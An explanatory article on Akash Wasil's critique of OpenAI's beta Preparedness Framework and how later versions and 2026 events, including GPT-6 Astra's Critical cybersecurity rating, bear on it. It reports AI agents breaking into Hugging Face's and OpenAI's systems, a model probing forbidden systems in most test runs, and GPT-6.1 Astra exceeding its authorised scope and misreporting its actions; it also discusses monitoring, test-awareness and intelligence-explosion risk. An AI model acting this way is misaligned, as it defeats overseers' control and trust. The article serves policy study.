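# Akash Wasil's assessment of OpenAI's beta Preparedness Framework

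## The beta framework and what Wasil praised in it

In *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, a blog post from January 2024, AI policy researcher Akash Wasil assessed the rules OpenAI uses to decide whether an AI model is too dangerous to release or develop further. OpenAI had published the first version of these rules, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, on 18 December 2023. Wasil wrote for LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in catastrophic risk from AI, and a copy appeared on the related Effective Altruism Forum on 2 January. He praised the way OpenAI had presented its rules, as well as some of their content, and made six main recommendations for changing them.

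Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI's was the second. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates the next two, from Google DeepMind and the start-up Magic, to May and July 2024, so Wasil could compare OpenAI's framework only with Anthropic's.

Wasil thought voluntary commitments from individual companies, such as this framework, would not be enough. He was more interested in rules that governments could apply to every company trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), for example through licensing. He believed the safest course would be a moratorium on developing superintelligence and a single international project on AGI safety. In the post, he set these views aside and tried to avoid the familiar complaint that competition will push every company to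 proceed carelessly regardless of its written commitments. He focused on what OpenAI's team had done well and what it could realistically change.

### How the beta framework works

The beta framework covers catastrophic risk only, which OpenAI defined as any risk that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage or severely harm or kill many people. OpenAI tests for four kinds of dangerous capability, the tracked categories, and gives a model one of four risk levels in each. Aleksander Mądry, who led the company's Preparedness team, had named the same four categories to a US Senate forum twelve days before publication, in *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI* (2023). In shortened form, the levels are these:

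| Tracked category | Low | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Helps only with side tasks such as translation | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks (for example, more than 2x time saved) | Builds high-value exploits against hardened targets unaided, or carries out a detailed attack plan unaided | Builds working exploits for unknown flaws across all software, or devises and executes novel attacks from a broad goal |
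| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats | About as useful as a textbook or search engine | Meaningfully helps experts create a known threat | Helps an expert develop a novel threat, or someone with basic training create a threat | Helps an expert develop a highly dangerous novel threat, helps anyone create a known one, or does the full engineering work itself |
| Persuasion | Matches a low-quality article | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper op-ed | Matches a "country-wide change agent" | Can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
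| Model autonomy | Takes single actions on instruction | Chains actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | Survives and replicates unaided, copies itself past current security, or does AI research fully autonomously |

OpenAI called these thresholds speculative and expected to refine them. It also promised to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers outside the four categories. In April 2025 it replaced the beta with a second version of the *Preparedness Framework*, which has three tracked categories.

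The framework calls for testing before, during and after training. OpenAI committed to testing at least whenever "effective compute" had more than doubled or a major algorithmic breakthrough had occurred. Effective compute is the amount of computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method that get more out of the same hardware. The interval matters because a model can gain abilities between tests. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, which Wasil recommended to readers who wanted a summary, Zvi Mowshowitz noted that Anthropic had committed to testing only at every fourfold increase.

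OpenAI gives each model two scores in each category. For the pre-mitigation score, it tests the model without safeguards. To find the worst the model can do, it writes prompts suited to the task and trains versions of the model for the misuse being tested. It then adds safeguards, which it calls mitigations, such as training the model to refuse or limiting access to trusted users, and repeats the tests for the post-mitigation score.

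OpenAI uses these scores to apply three "safety baselines". The security baseline uses the score before safeguards. By the time a model reaches High in any category, OpenAI must have hardened its defences against theft, since a stolen copy may escape OpenAI's controls. The baselines for deployment and further development use the score after safeguards. OpenAI may deploy only models that score Medium or below, and may continue developing only those that score High or below. A bad score in one category is enough to trigger a restriction, even if the other scores are good. If a model reaches Critical before safeguards, OpenAI also requires dependable evidence that the model will not start tasks of that severity without explicit instruction.

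The Preparedness team runs the tests, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and recommends a course of action. The chief executive or a delegate then decides, and the board of directors can reverse the decision.

A hypothetical example shows how the baselines interact. Suppose a new model scores High in cybersecurity before safeguards, because it can carry out a detailed plan of attack on a well-defended network without human help, and Low in every other category. OpenAI trains the model to refuse such requests and restricts its cyber functions to vetted security firms. It then retests the model, again trying to elicit its most dangerous capabilities, and the score falls to Medium. OpenAI may now release the model and continue developing it, but must keep the hardened security in place because that requirement depends on the score before safeguards.

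If the same model scores High in autonomy even after safeguards, OpenAI may not release it, despite its Medium score in cybersecurity. OpenAI may still develop it further, and the release baseline does not restrict its use inside the company, because OpenAI defined deployment as release "for external impact". Development must stop only if the model scores Critical after safeguards, and even then OpenAI may continue work that makes it safer.

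### The praise for presentation

Wasil expected some readers to wonder why he spent so much of the post on style. He answered that policymakers are extremely busy, often with ten or more priorities, so the impression a document leaves after a quick skim has a real effect on policy. He thought experts in a field easily underestimate this effect.

Wasil had some relevant experience from May and June 2023, when he held some 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staffers while working for the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. He described the meetings, under the name Orpheus, in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*, a dialogue with another forum member, hath. The typical staffer he met was eager to learn about AI and had "100 priorities". Afterwards he wished that he had brought a one-page summary from the start, and that his organisation's twenty-odd-page response to a government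 consultation had been much shorter. He had also helped to draft the Center's public statement on AI risk, and guessed that work on one good sentence had done more than a hundred times as much good as many of his other projects.

This background helps explain his hostility to how Anthropic had presented its policy. In an earlier comment under an essay defending responsible scaling policies, Wasil wrote that policymakers might come away with a "misleadingly positive impression" of them. He found the commitments vague, and largely promises to work out the hard parts later. He also resented the tone of the main posts promoting the approach, which he read as treating supporters of a moratorium as unrealistic and asking the public to trust the industry.

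Wasil liked the name of OpenAI's document. He wanted policymakers to ask what there is to prepare for, and the word "preparedness" prompts that question. "Responsible scaling", by contrast, takes for granted that companies can scale up their models responsibly. Mowshowitz liked the change of name for much the same reason. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* has since used "preparedness frameworks" in its subtitle as a general term for such documents. This suggests that the name caught on with at least one policy organisation, but doesn't show that it made any official more worried.

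Wasil also praised the framework's clarity. He found it easy to tell what OpenAI planned to do and why, whereas Anthropic's policy seemed to him to contain corporate material meant to make the company look serious. He conceded that this might be his own taste, but he was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would find OpenAI's document much clearer. He proposed testing this by giving policymakers an hour with each document and then asking them to summarise its concrete points.

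Wasil did not run this test, so the 80% is the personal judgement of a reader who already disliked the other document, though his meetings in Congress give it some weight. The test would also show less than he wanted, because he valued the beta framework for being both clearer and more "concern-inducing", and a summary exercise measures only clarity. It would also favour a document with fewer details to remember, and Wasil himself thought Anthropic had made more specific commitments than OpenAI on at least one subject, protecting models against theft.

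Wasil's last compliment was for OpenAI's openness to feedback. OpenAI had labelled the document a beta, said repeatedly that it expected to revise it, and given an email address for comments. Wasil took this as a useful signal to policymakers that nobody yet fully knows how to handle these risks. He acknowledged that OpenAI might incorporate feedback well, or might simply be good at writing in a way that makes people like him feel heard, but he gave the team the benefit of the doubt. Readers could tell which was true only from later revisions, and the next one came sixteen months after the December 2023 version.

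### The praise for content

Wasil applauded OpenAI for being "relatively concrete" about the conditions under which it would pause development or deployment. "Relatively" matters because the beta framework only partly meets the standard he had set in an earlier comment. He had said a good policy would contain specific tests for specific capabilities, a definite consequence when a model crosses a line, safeguards chosen in advance with reasons to expect them to work, evidence that the tests would be ready in time, and some way to deal with rivals who take less care. The framework does well on consequences, since a High or Critical rating leads to a stated restriction. It does much less well on safeguards, the subject of one of his recommendations, and it doesn't address careless rivals, a problem he had agreed not to press. His praise makes most sense as a comparison with Anthropic's policy.

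Wasil particularly praised the sample tests, the graded risk levels and the plans for emergencies. In the sample test he quoted, professionals with doctorates in fields such as virology try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent. Some have only a search engine, while others also have GPT, and OpenAI compares their success on accuracy, completeness and innovation. This is much more specific than a promise to "test for biological risk" because it names the participants and the baseline, and it rightly measures how much the model adds to what people can already find.

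The example, however, gives its results only as "X% vs X%". It comes from a template scorecard that OpenAI marked as purely illustrative, so it did not show the public how any real model had scored. More seriously, the thresholds are also placeholders. In a neighbouring example, a model counts as Low if fewer than "X%" more participants find a DNA supplier that does not screen its orders. Without a value for X, nobody outside the company could tell when a result would move a model from Low to Medium. According to Mowshowitz, one biologist dismissed the proposed procedure as nonsense. Mowshowitz thought this too harsh because OpenAI had not yet meant the procedure as instructions someone could run.

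Six weeks after the beta framework, OpenAI published *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), a study of 50 biology experts and 50 student-level participants. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use the internet alone and half to use the internet and GPT-4. The experts with GPT-4 had a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, which is close to what the beta framework means by a pre-mitigation test. Every participant did five tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. On a 10-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with GPT-4 for experts and 0.25 points higher for students. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with 100 participants the study could have detected only very large effects.

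The study supports Wasil's praise, since the sample test described work that OpenAI was able and willing to do. But it did not supply the missing number, and OpenAI still had no settled rule for turning a test result into a risk level. For the analysis, OpenAI treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a level of increased concern. It found that somewhat more people reached that score with the model's help on almost every task, though the differences were again not statistically significant. OpenAI wrote that it was uncertain how meaningful the increases were, and that the field still needed research on what size of effect should cause alarm.

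The same difficulty affects the graded levels. Wasil liked them because they show readers which risks OpenAI would find unacceptable and how it expects risks to grow before reaching that point. The table supports this, and a single line between safe and unsafe would have told a policymaker far less. But some levels are much easier to measure than others. The medium level for cybersecurity gives an example figure, more than double the time saved, which a tester could check by timing tasks. The high level for persuasion depends on a comparison with a "country-wide change agent", for which OpenAI gave no measure.

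## Recommendations on dangerous capabilities and sufficient safeguards

### General ability and separate categories

Suppose OpenAI finds that a new model can design a novel biological weapon. Under the beta framework, OpenAI can train the model until it stops doing so, test it again, and release it if the new score is low enough. Wasil thought this ignored the broader ability revealed by the first test, since a model that can design a new pathogen probably reasons very well about science in general, and removing one use of that reasoning leaves the rest in place. He wanted OpenAI to keep its tracked categories but add tiers like Anthropic's AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set required protections based on what a model can do. Once a model reached a tier, OpenAI would have to take the matching precautions even if it could train away the particular dangerous skill.

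OpenAI (2023) gave three reasons for scoring each category separately. Testers can draw out more of a model's abilities when they tailor their prompts and extra training to one kind of misuse. Specialists can design better tests for their own fields. Separate scores also allow narrow safeguards, which reduce the need for "broader, more disruptive actions". OpenAI added that abilities in different fields may improve at different rates.

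Wasil objects mainly to the narrow safeguards. The security baseline partly addresses his objection, because retraining a model does not relax it. But a High score in biology does not require OpenAI to be more careful about the same model's abilities in other areas, even though OpenAI acknowledged that its risk categories probably interact.

Anthropic's tiers were a weaker precedent than Wasil suggested. He wrote that ASLs roughly correspond to general capabilities, but under Anthropic's 2023 policy a model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with tools such as search engines, or if it showed low-level autonomous capabilities. Those are specific dangers, much like the ones in OpenAI's framework. Anthropic even gave a program that only plays chess as an example of ASL-1, the lowest tier, and greater skill at chess would not raise its tier. More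 importantly, when a model tested as dangerous, Anthropic's policy required the protections listed for its tier, while OpenAI's framework let safeguards lower the risk score itself.

In the 2025 version, OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on safeguarded models, calling this a "flawed approach". A model's capability level now stays as tested, and OpenAI judges the safeguards separately. This addresses much of Wasil's complaint without adding tiers.

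The categories remain separate, though OpenAI changed the list. It now tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, and has dropped the Low and Medium levels because they played no part in its decisions. It removed persuasion, which it judged did not fit its definition of severe harm. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "Research Category", which OpenAI studies but has not yet set thresholds for. Some other Research Categories, such as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, are closer to the general abilities Wasil had in mind. If a model has that ability and is also High or Critical in any tracked category, OpenAI plans to require a report on the danger of the model itself acting harmfully.

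GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how uneven a model's abilities can be. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in self-improvement. The security lab Irregular found that it solved 86 of 226 challenges in attacking real software and hardware, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34. Yet Astra scored about the same as Sol on two of the four tests that OpenAI uses to look for Critical ability in biology. These tests are only proxies, and OpenAI found it difficult to set thresholds for them, but the pattern supports its argument that fields advance at different rates. A single tier for general ability would have hidden this difference between fields.

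OpenAI nevertheless responded to the rating by restricting and monitoring Astra's work with software tools in general, including work unrelated to cybersecurity. Wasil wanted tiers to trigger broad restrictions like these, and OpenAI achieved this through one category.

### What counts as a sufficient safeguard

Wasil thought much of the beta framework's value depended on how good the safeguards had to be before OpenAI could lower a model's risk level. OpenAI's wording on this could be read very differently. On a loose reading, OpenAI could fine-tune a dangerous model until PhD students could no longer trick it into giving them designs for biological weapons. On a strict reading, OpenAI would stop until it had fundamental new insights into how its models work and strong evidence that the model in question was extremely unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

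Wasil asked OpenAI to give examples of safeguards it would accept, or to say that it knew of none. He also wanted it to name in writing any measures it already knew were inadequate, such as training a model against the test suite until it stopped failing. The beta framework is particularly vulnerable to this kind of training because OpenAI runs the same tests before and after adding safeguards. A model can learn to pass those tests without becoming much safer in situations they don't cover, a problem that John Wentworth, another LessWrong writer, had also raised.

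The beta framework names several kinds of safeguard but doesn't specify how well any of them must work. Wasil would have accepted an admission that OpenAI didn't yet know, so OpenAI's inexperience is a poor defence against his request. It might still have been a good reason not to list approved methods in 2023, when OpenAI had never protected a High model, because an early list could have committed it to weak ones.

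In the 2025 version, OpenAI replaced the requirement to lower a score with a requirement to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It first identifies how a particular release could lead to such harm. For each possibility, it chooses safeguards, decides how to measure their effectiveness, and sets the level they must reach. It collects the results in a Safeguards Report, which also covers the remaining risk and the limits of the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group then recommends release, asks for more testing, or proposes stronger safeguards or a more limited release.

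OpenAI also supplied the examples Wasil wanted, with ways to test them. To argue that malicious users cannot obtain dangerous help, for instance, it might train the model to refuse and then pay outsiders to try to get around the refusals. To argue that only trustworthy people have access, it might verify identities and check whether banned users can return. It listed separate arguments for cases where the model causes harm on its own. But OpenAI described all of these as illustrations and set no general figure for how often a safeguard may fail, so two careful readers could still disagree about whether a given model passes.

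For Critical models, OpenAI came closer to the admission Wasil had asked for. It committed to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for that level, which implied that it did not yet know what they were.

Another addition, by contrast, lets OpenAI relax its requirements in an area if a rival releases a High or Critical model there without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The argument for this is that withholding an ability prevents little harm once anyone can get it elsewhere. But what counts as "sufficient" then depends partly on the least careful competitor. If that company has almost no safeguards, OpenAI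 can easily have stronger ones, so nearly all the protection comes from OpenAI's own judgement about overall risk.

### GPT-6 Astra as a test

OpenAI first had to apply its rules for Critical models in August 2026. It was already dealing with a security failure in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Astra was not involved, but in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026) describe the pauses that followed. Several of these pauses affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour.

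| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Between the Hugging Face incident and 18 August | Paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it secured its research systems |
| 7 August | Announced that Astra might be Critical, and paused internal work on it that did not meet stricter security rules |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs were still on hold |
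| 28 August | Restarted the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity, the first such rating for any of its models, while still holding back some smaller experimental runs |
| 3 September | Released Astra, with its most advanced cybersecurity functions reserved at first for a small group of testers |

OpenAI required protection against people misusing Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions that nobody had authorised. To guard against misuse, it strengthened the model's refusals, added filters outside the model, and applied tighter limits to suspicious accounts. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden cybersecurity help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. To guard against unauthorised actions, OpenAI isolated its research systems, encrypted saved copies of the model, and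 required Astra to pass alignment tests before wider use inside the company. It also monitored Astra's reasoning and actions so it could stop dangerous work, although it found Astra harder to monitor than Sol.

In one alignment test based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol tried to reach forbidden systems in 56% of runs, and Astra in none. That is a large improvement on a relevant problem. But OpenAI later added to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings, and that a model's awareness of being tested limits what such results can show.

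This response was much more demanding than Wasil's loose reading, since OpenAI used several kinds of safeguard and accepted delays and high computing costs to put them in place. But the response fell well short of his strict reading. OpenAI did not claim any fundamental new understanding of its models, and it released Astra less than four weeks after first announcing that the model might be Critical.

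Whether OpenAI kept to the 2025 version is harder to decide. It had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards, and had expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it planned to slow development until the right safeguards were ready. Some training continued under stricter controls, which OpenAI announced in blog posts instead of a revised framework. In its defence, it began specifying the controls as soon as it suspected a Critical rating, and it stopped work that did not comply. This is a fair reading of the promise, but it makes the promise weaker than "halt" suggests, because OpenAI writes the standard itself and can resume work as soon as it has done so.

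The beta framework would have been stricter in some respects. In it, OpenAI committed to having safeguards ready by the time a model reached Critical, but it was still strengthening Astra's safeguards after it saw the warning signs. The beta framework would also have required dependable evidence that Astra would not start Critical-level tasks on its own. In the 2025 version, such evidence is only one of several ways to show that a model is under control, though OpenAI did collect it for Astra. The beta framework would also have required a retest score of Medium before release. OpenAI published no such score because it had abandoned the method, and a refusal rate of 91.5% on deliberately difficult requests cannot be converted into one.

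Astra might not have been rated Critical under the beta definitions. In 2023, one route to that rating required a model to build working exploits for unknown flaws across all software projects. The 2025 wording refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and OpenAI's description of Astra closely follows it. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI left the other route unchanged, and Astra could still have qualified that way, by planning and carrying out novel attacks from a broad goal. If it hadn't, it would have been rated High, and OpenAI could have continued developing it without a pause.

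### The High threshold for autonomy

Wasil's third recommendation concerns a model that OpenAI could use without releasing it. In the beta framework, a model scores High in autonomy if it can carry out "open-ended, novel ML [machine learning] tasks on a production ML codebase" and so take a significant step towards self-improvement. OpenAI's example is a model that writes the code to train a new model that is better at editing software.

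The release baseline does not cover internal use, so OpenAI could use such a model for its own research. Wasil thought there was a substantial chance that this would lead to an intelligence explosion. The model would help researchers finish a more capable successor sooner, that successor would take over more of the research, and each cycle would be shorter than the last. People outside the company might learn of this only after several cycles.

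OpenAI accepted that a High model would speed up AI research immediately, but thought this did not yet show that the model could organise continual improvement over time. The gains might be limited, and the model would still need computing power and other resources it did not control. OpenAI therefore placed the danger of an intelligence explosion at Critical, where a model can do AI research entirely by itself.

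The disagreement is about whether a model must be able to run the whole process alone. OpenAI's reasoning is convincing for a model working alone, but inside the company the model would work with expert researchers who could supply the long-term planning it lacked and who already had a great deal of computing power. A shortage of computing power might still slow the process, so the outcome Wasil described was far from certain, but a model could contribute to it well before reaching Critical.

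Wasil recommended that OpenAI either lower the threshold or describe procedures to prevent an uncontrolled intelligence explosion. Lowering the High threshold would have achieved little by itself, because the framework allows OpenAI to develop High models and use them internally. To restrict those models, OpenAI would have had to reclassify this ability as Critical, so procedures for internal use were the more direct remedy.

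In the 2025 version, OpenAI made AI self-improvement its own tracked category. A model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It is rated Critical if it is a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example of such a speedup is going from o1 to o3 in four weeks.

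The second test for Critical would come very late, because after three months at five times the 2024 rate, OpenAI would already have made fifteen months of progress at the old rate. The test for a superhuman research scientist could give an earlier warning, if OpenAI can recognise such a system when it appears.

The rules for internal use are also uneven. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal deployment of a model that is High in cybersecurity, but only stronger security for one that is High in self-improvement, the category Wasil was worried about. Security can stop someone from stealing the model, but it doesn't control how quickly OpenAI's own staff improve it. OpenAI did extend its testing to AI agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability, so it should at least know more about the agents it uses.

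Astra did not reach High in self-improvement. In one test, it solved 78% of 41 real problems from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days. That score was below the level that OpenAI treats as a sign of High capability. OpenAI still placed tight controls on internal use of Astra, including a period of restricted access before it made the model widely available to staff as a coding agent. OpenAI said these safeguards were needed because of Astra's cybersecurity abilities and its capacity to act autonomously. A model equally useful for research but weaker at hacking might have faced far fewer restrictions.

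OpenAI's next version reached the High threshold in self-improvement. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with this rating on 17 November, eleven weeks after its predecessor. A model that can stand in for a capable research engineer is close to what Wasil described in 2024. Astra is also rated Critical in cybersecurity, so the controls attached to that rating apply to it. But its High rating in self-improvement does not itself trigger the procedures Wasil asked for.

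### The announced rewrite

OpenAI may yet add such procedures. On 18 August 2026 it announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, described this as a rewrite of the company's rules. OpenAI did not appear to have published the new version by early December. OpenAI (2026) had already published a separate Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May, which explains how the company's practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union.

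OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argued that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, the kind of organised, evidence-based argument about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an aspiration and wrote that it was working on a framework to codify the practice. In a 2024 paper on "affirmative safety", Wasil and several co-authors had similarly argued that developers of high-risk AI should have to present positive evidence that they are keeping risks below acceptable limits.

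A safety case would put the burden of proof on the company that wants to continue, as Wasil's strict reading does, but it would not determine how much evidence is enough. In the 2024 paper, Wasil and his co-authors wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of risk, whereas OpenAI sets it under the Preparedness Framework.

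## Recommendations on who decides, security and emergency drills

### A veto over development and release

Suppose the head of OpenAI's Preparedness team concludes that a new model has an unacceptable chance of causing a catastrophe, and the chief executive thinks it is safe. Under the beta framework, the chief executive's view prevails unless the board steps in. A decision passes through four steps:

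1. The Preparedness team tests the models, tracks misuse, and sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board.
2. The group assesses the case. Its chair, who has the last word within the group, sends the case to the leadership with proposed next steps and the reasons for them.
3. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the decision.
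4. The board can review the decision, ask for more information, reverse it, or order a different course.

OpenAI wrote that its leaders may also skip the second step and decide without the group, which therefore cannot "filibuster". Without this rule, an advisory body could hold up a release indefinitely by never finishing its review. But the leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, after consulting the board, and membership rotates every year. OpenAI also told the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, and to treat a pause as the last resort.

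Wasil objected that this left essentially all the power with the leadership. He acknowledged that the board could overturn decisions, but wrote only that it "might be able to" remove the chief executive. Less than two months earlier, the board had dismissed Sam Altman and then taken him back within days. Like Mowshowitz, Wasil wanted several people to be able to stop a dangerous model. He proposed giving the group's chair and the head of the Preparedness team a veto over development and deployment, so that either could stop a model if they had serious doubts.

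One reader commented on the post that a veto would change who got the job. Without it, OpenAI might appoint someone with deeper understanding, more independence or more caution. That person would have to rely on persuasion, but might still protect the public better than someone with a veto who failed to notice reasons to use it.

This is a serious problem under the beta framework, because a chief executive who worries about a veto has a reason to choose someone unlikely to use it. But it is a stronger argument against letting the leadership appoint the chair than against the veto itself. If only the board could appoint and remove the chair, the effect would be much weaker. The reply also relies on persuasion, and Wasil was worried about cases where persuasion has failed. His proposal still needs a rule on appointments, because a veto may not last if the leadership can replace the chair.

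OpenAI did not add the vetoes to the 2025 version. It kept the "filibuster" clause and the leadership's power of appointment, and stated that the leadership decides whether to release a model and accepts any remaining risk. However, the group gained the final say on whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases. It also reviews the test results and can determine that a model has crossed a capability threshold, which triggers the safeguard requirements.

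The larger change was at board level, where OpenAI gave oversight to a Safety and Security Committee. The committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can still reverse the leadership's decisions. In October 2025, the committee's powers became part of OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware over its corporate restructuring. The committee can now require further safeguards or halt a release, even if the model meets OpenAI's thresholds. The committee is part of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

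This is the closest OpenAI has come to what Wasil wanted, and it avoids much of the problem with appointments. But the committee's members don't run the tests, so they depend on staff to tell them when something is wrong. The 2025 version of the framework does not require the committee's approval before a release, and the people who know the test results best can still only advise.

It is also less clear who would hold the veto Wasil proposed for the head of the Preparedness team. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July 2026 and divided its work among senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said it had research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. Two months earlier, OpenAI's *Frontier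 Governance Framework* had still listed a Head of Preparedness among the people who could propose changes to it. Constantin argued that no single team now had the whole picture. If so, Jain would be a more natural choice to hold the veto than any of the research leaders, because she could weigh dangers that cross their fields.

### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

Jain publicly explained OpenAI's most prominent decision not to release a model. The company had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not. The model had fallen short on safety, and OpenAI said it "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

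Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that the model did worse than its predecessor on two tests, one of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and one of how it reported its actions. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, called this a potentially dangerous combination. A model that exceeds its instructions is harder to correct if it also misreports what it did.

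Jain's explanation does not show that she made the decision. Under the 2025 version, that decision belonged to the chief executive or a delegate, and the board could reverse it. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI will give up a planned release because of poor alignment results, even though its safety staff have no veto. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if those staff objected and the chief executive disagreed.

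OpenAI has given staff more direct authority over training. In August 2026, it described a new system that monitors its models' activity during research. If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Like a veto, this puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, but it applies to a particular piece of work rather than the decision to release a model.

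### Security of model weights

Whoever copies a model's weights can run it without OpenAI's safeguards. Wasil warned that a malicious group could use a stolen model to cause a catastrophe directly, or that the theft could accelerate an arms race between companies or countries. He asked OpenAI to add a section on protecting weights and say what security it planned.

The beta framework already has a short section on "asset protection", which sets the security baseline for High models. OpenAI gave examples of what this might require, such as limiting access to a named list of people and running the model only in restricted environments. But it didn't specify which attackers these measures had to withstand, and it left the assessment to its own security team.

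The choice of attacker makes a large difference. Strong passwords and access logs may defeat a criminal who is trying to break in from outside, while an intelligence service might recruit an employee who already has access. Wasil took his model from Anthropic's policy, which distinguished between states and other attackers, and proposed a stricter version:

| Rule | When it applies | Non-state thieves | States |
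|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2023 policy | ASL-3 models | Unlikely to succeed | Can succeed only at significant expense |
| Beta framework | High in any tracked category | Not specified | Not specified |
| Wasil's first stage | Before OpenAI develops a High model | Unable to steal it | Not specified |
| Wasil's second stage | Before OpenAI develops a Critical model, or one that is High in autonomy | Unable to steal it | Unable to steal it |
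| 2025 version | High in any tracked category | Not specified | Not specified |

He singled out autonomy because a state that stole such a model could use it to speed up its own AI research.

Naming an attacker lets outside testers imitate it to check whether the defences work. But Wasil's wording would be very hard to satisfy, because no company can prove that a determined state cannot steal its models. A company that promised this would have to stop development or declare the standard met on weak evidence. Anthropic's wording about expense is easier to defend because a company can estimate what an attack would cost. Wasil's proposal would work better with a similar qualification, although that would also make it less protective.

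In the 2025 version, OpenAI describes its methods in much more detail. For High models, it requires several overlapping layers of defence, access limited to what each job needs, approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, round-the-clock monitoring, and independent audits. It refers to "external and internal adversaries" and to established security standards, but does not specify how capable an adversary its defences must stop. An auditor can therefore use the list to check that the measures are in place, but not to determine whether they would be enough against a state.

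Wasil eventually got something close to the section he had requested. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI says it protects unreleased model weights by encrypting them in storage and in transit, requiring several people to approve access, and keeping detailed logs. It also screens its staff and watches for unusual activity by insiders. Again, OpenAI does not specify what kind of attacker these measures must be able to stop.

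The Hugging Face incident exposed a threat that fits neither of Wasil's groups of thieves, because the attackers were OpenAI's own models. OpenAI was testing them with reduced safeguards, and according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, they also compromised parts of the company's internal research infrastructure. OpenAI had anticipated something similar in the beta framework, which classes a model as Critical in autonomy if it can get past current security to copy itself. But the beta's hardened security was mainly a defence against people taking a model, and a model running inside the company already has access that an outside thief would have to gain.

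After the incident, OpenAI began requiring stronger isolation for programs that run code written by its models. It also redesigned its network controls so that breaking into one service would not by itself give access to the internet or other internal networks. These changes should also help against human attackers who get into one system.

### Emergency procedures and drills

The beta framework has a fast-track procedure for severe risks that develop too quickly for the normal process, for example because of a sudden change in OpenAI's understanding of a model's safety. Wasil praised it as a way for the Preparedness team to communicate directly with the leadership. The written procedure is less direct, because the team asks the Safety Advisory Group to process its report urgently and the group's chair coordinates with the leadership on any immediate response. OpenAI set no deadline for this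 and did not require the relevant work to stop in the meantime.

OpenAI planned to practise for such emergencies with safety drills. It wanted staff to build "muscle memory" and work out good default responses, and how well they would hold up under pressure from the company's business and culture. In a drill, for instance, managers might learn on a Friday evening that a model due for release on Monday can help a novice make a biological weapon. They would have to find out who could delay the release, whether those people were reachable, and what evidence they needed.

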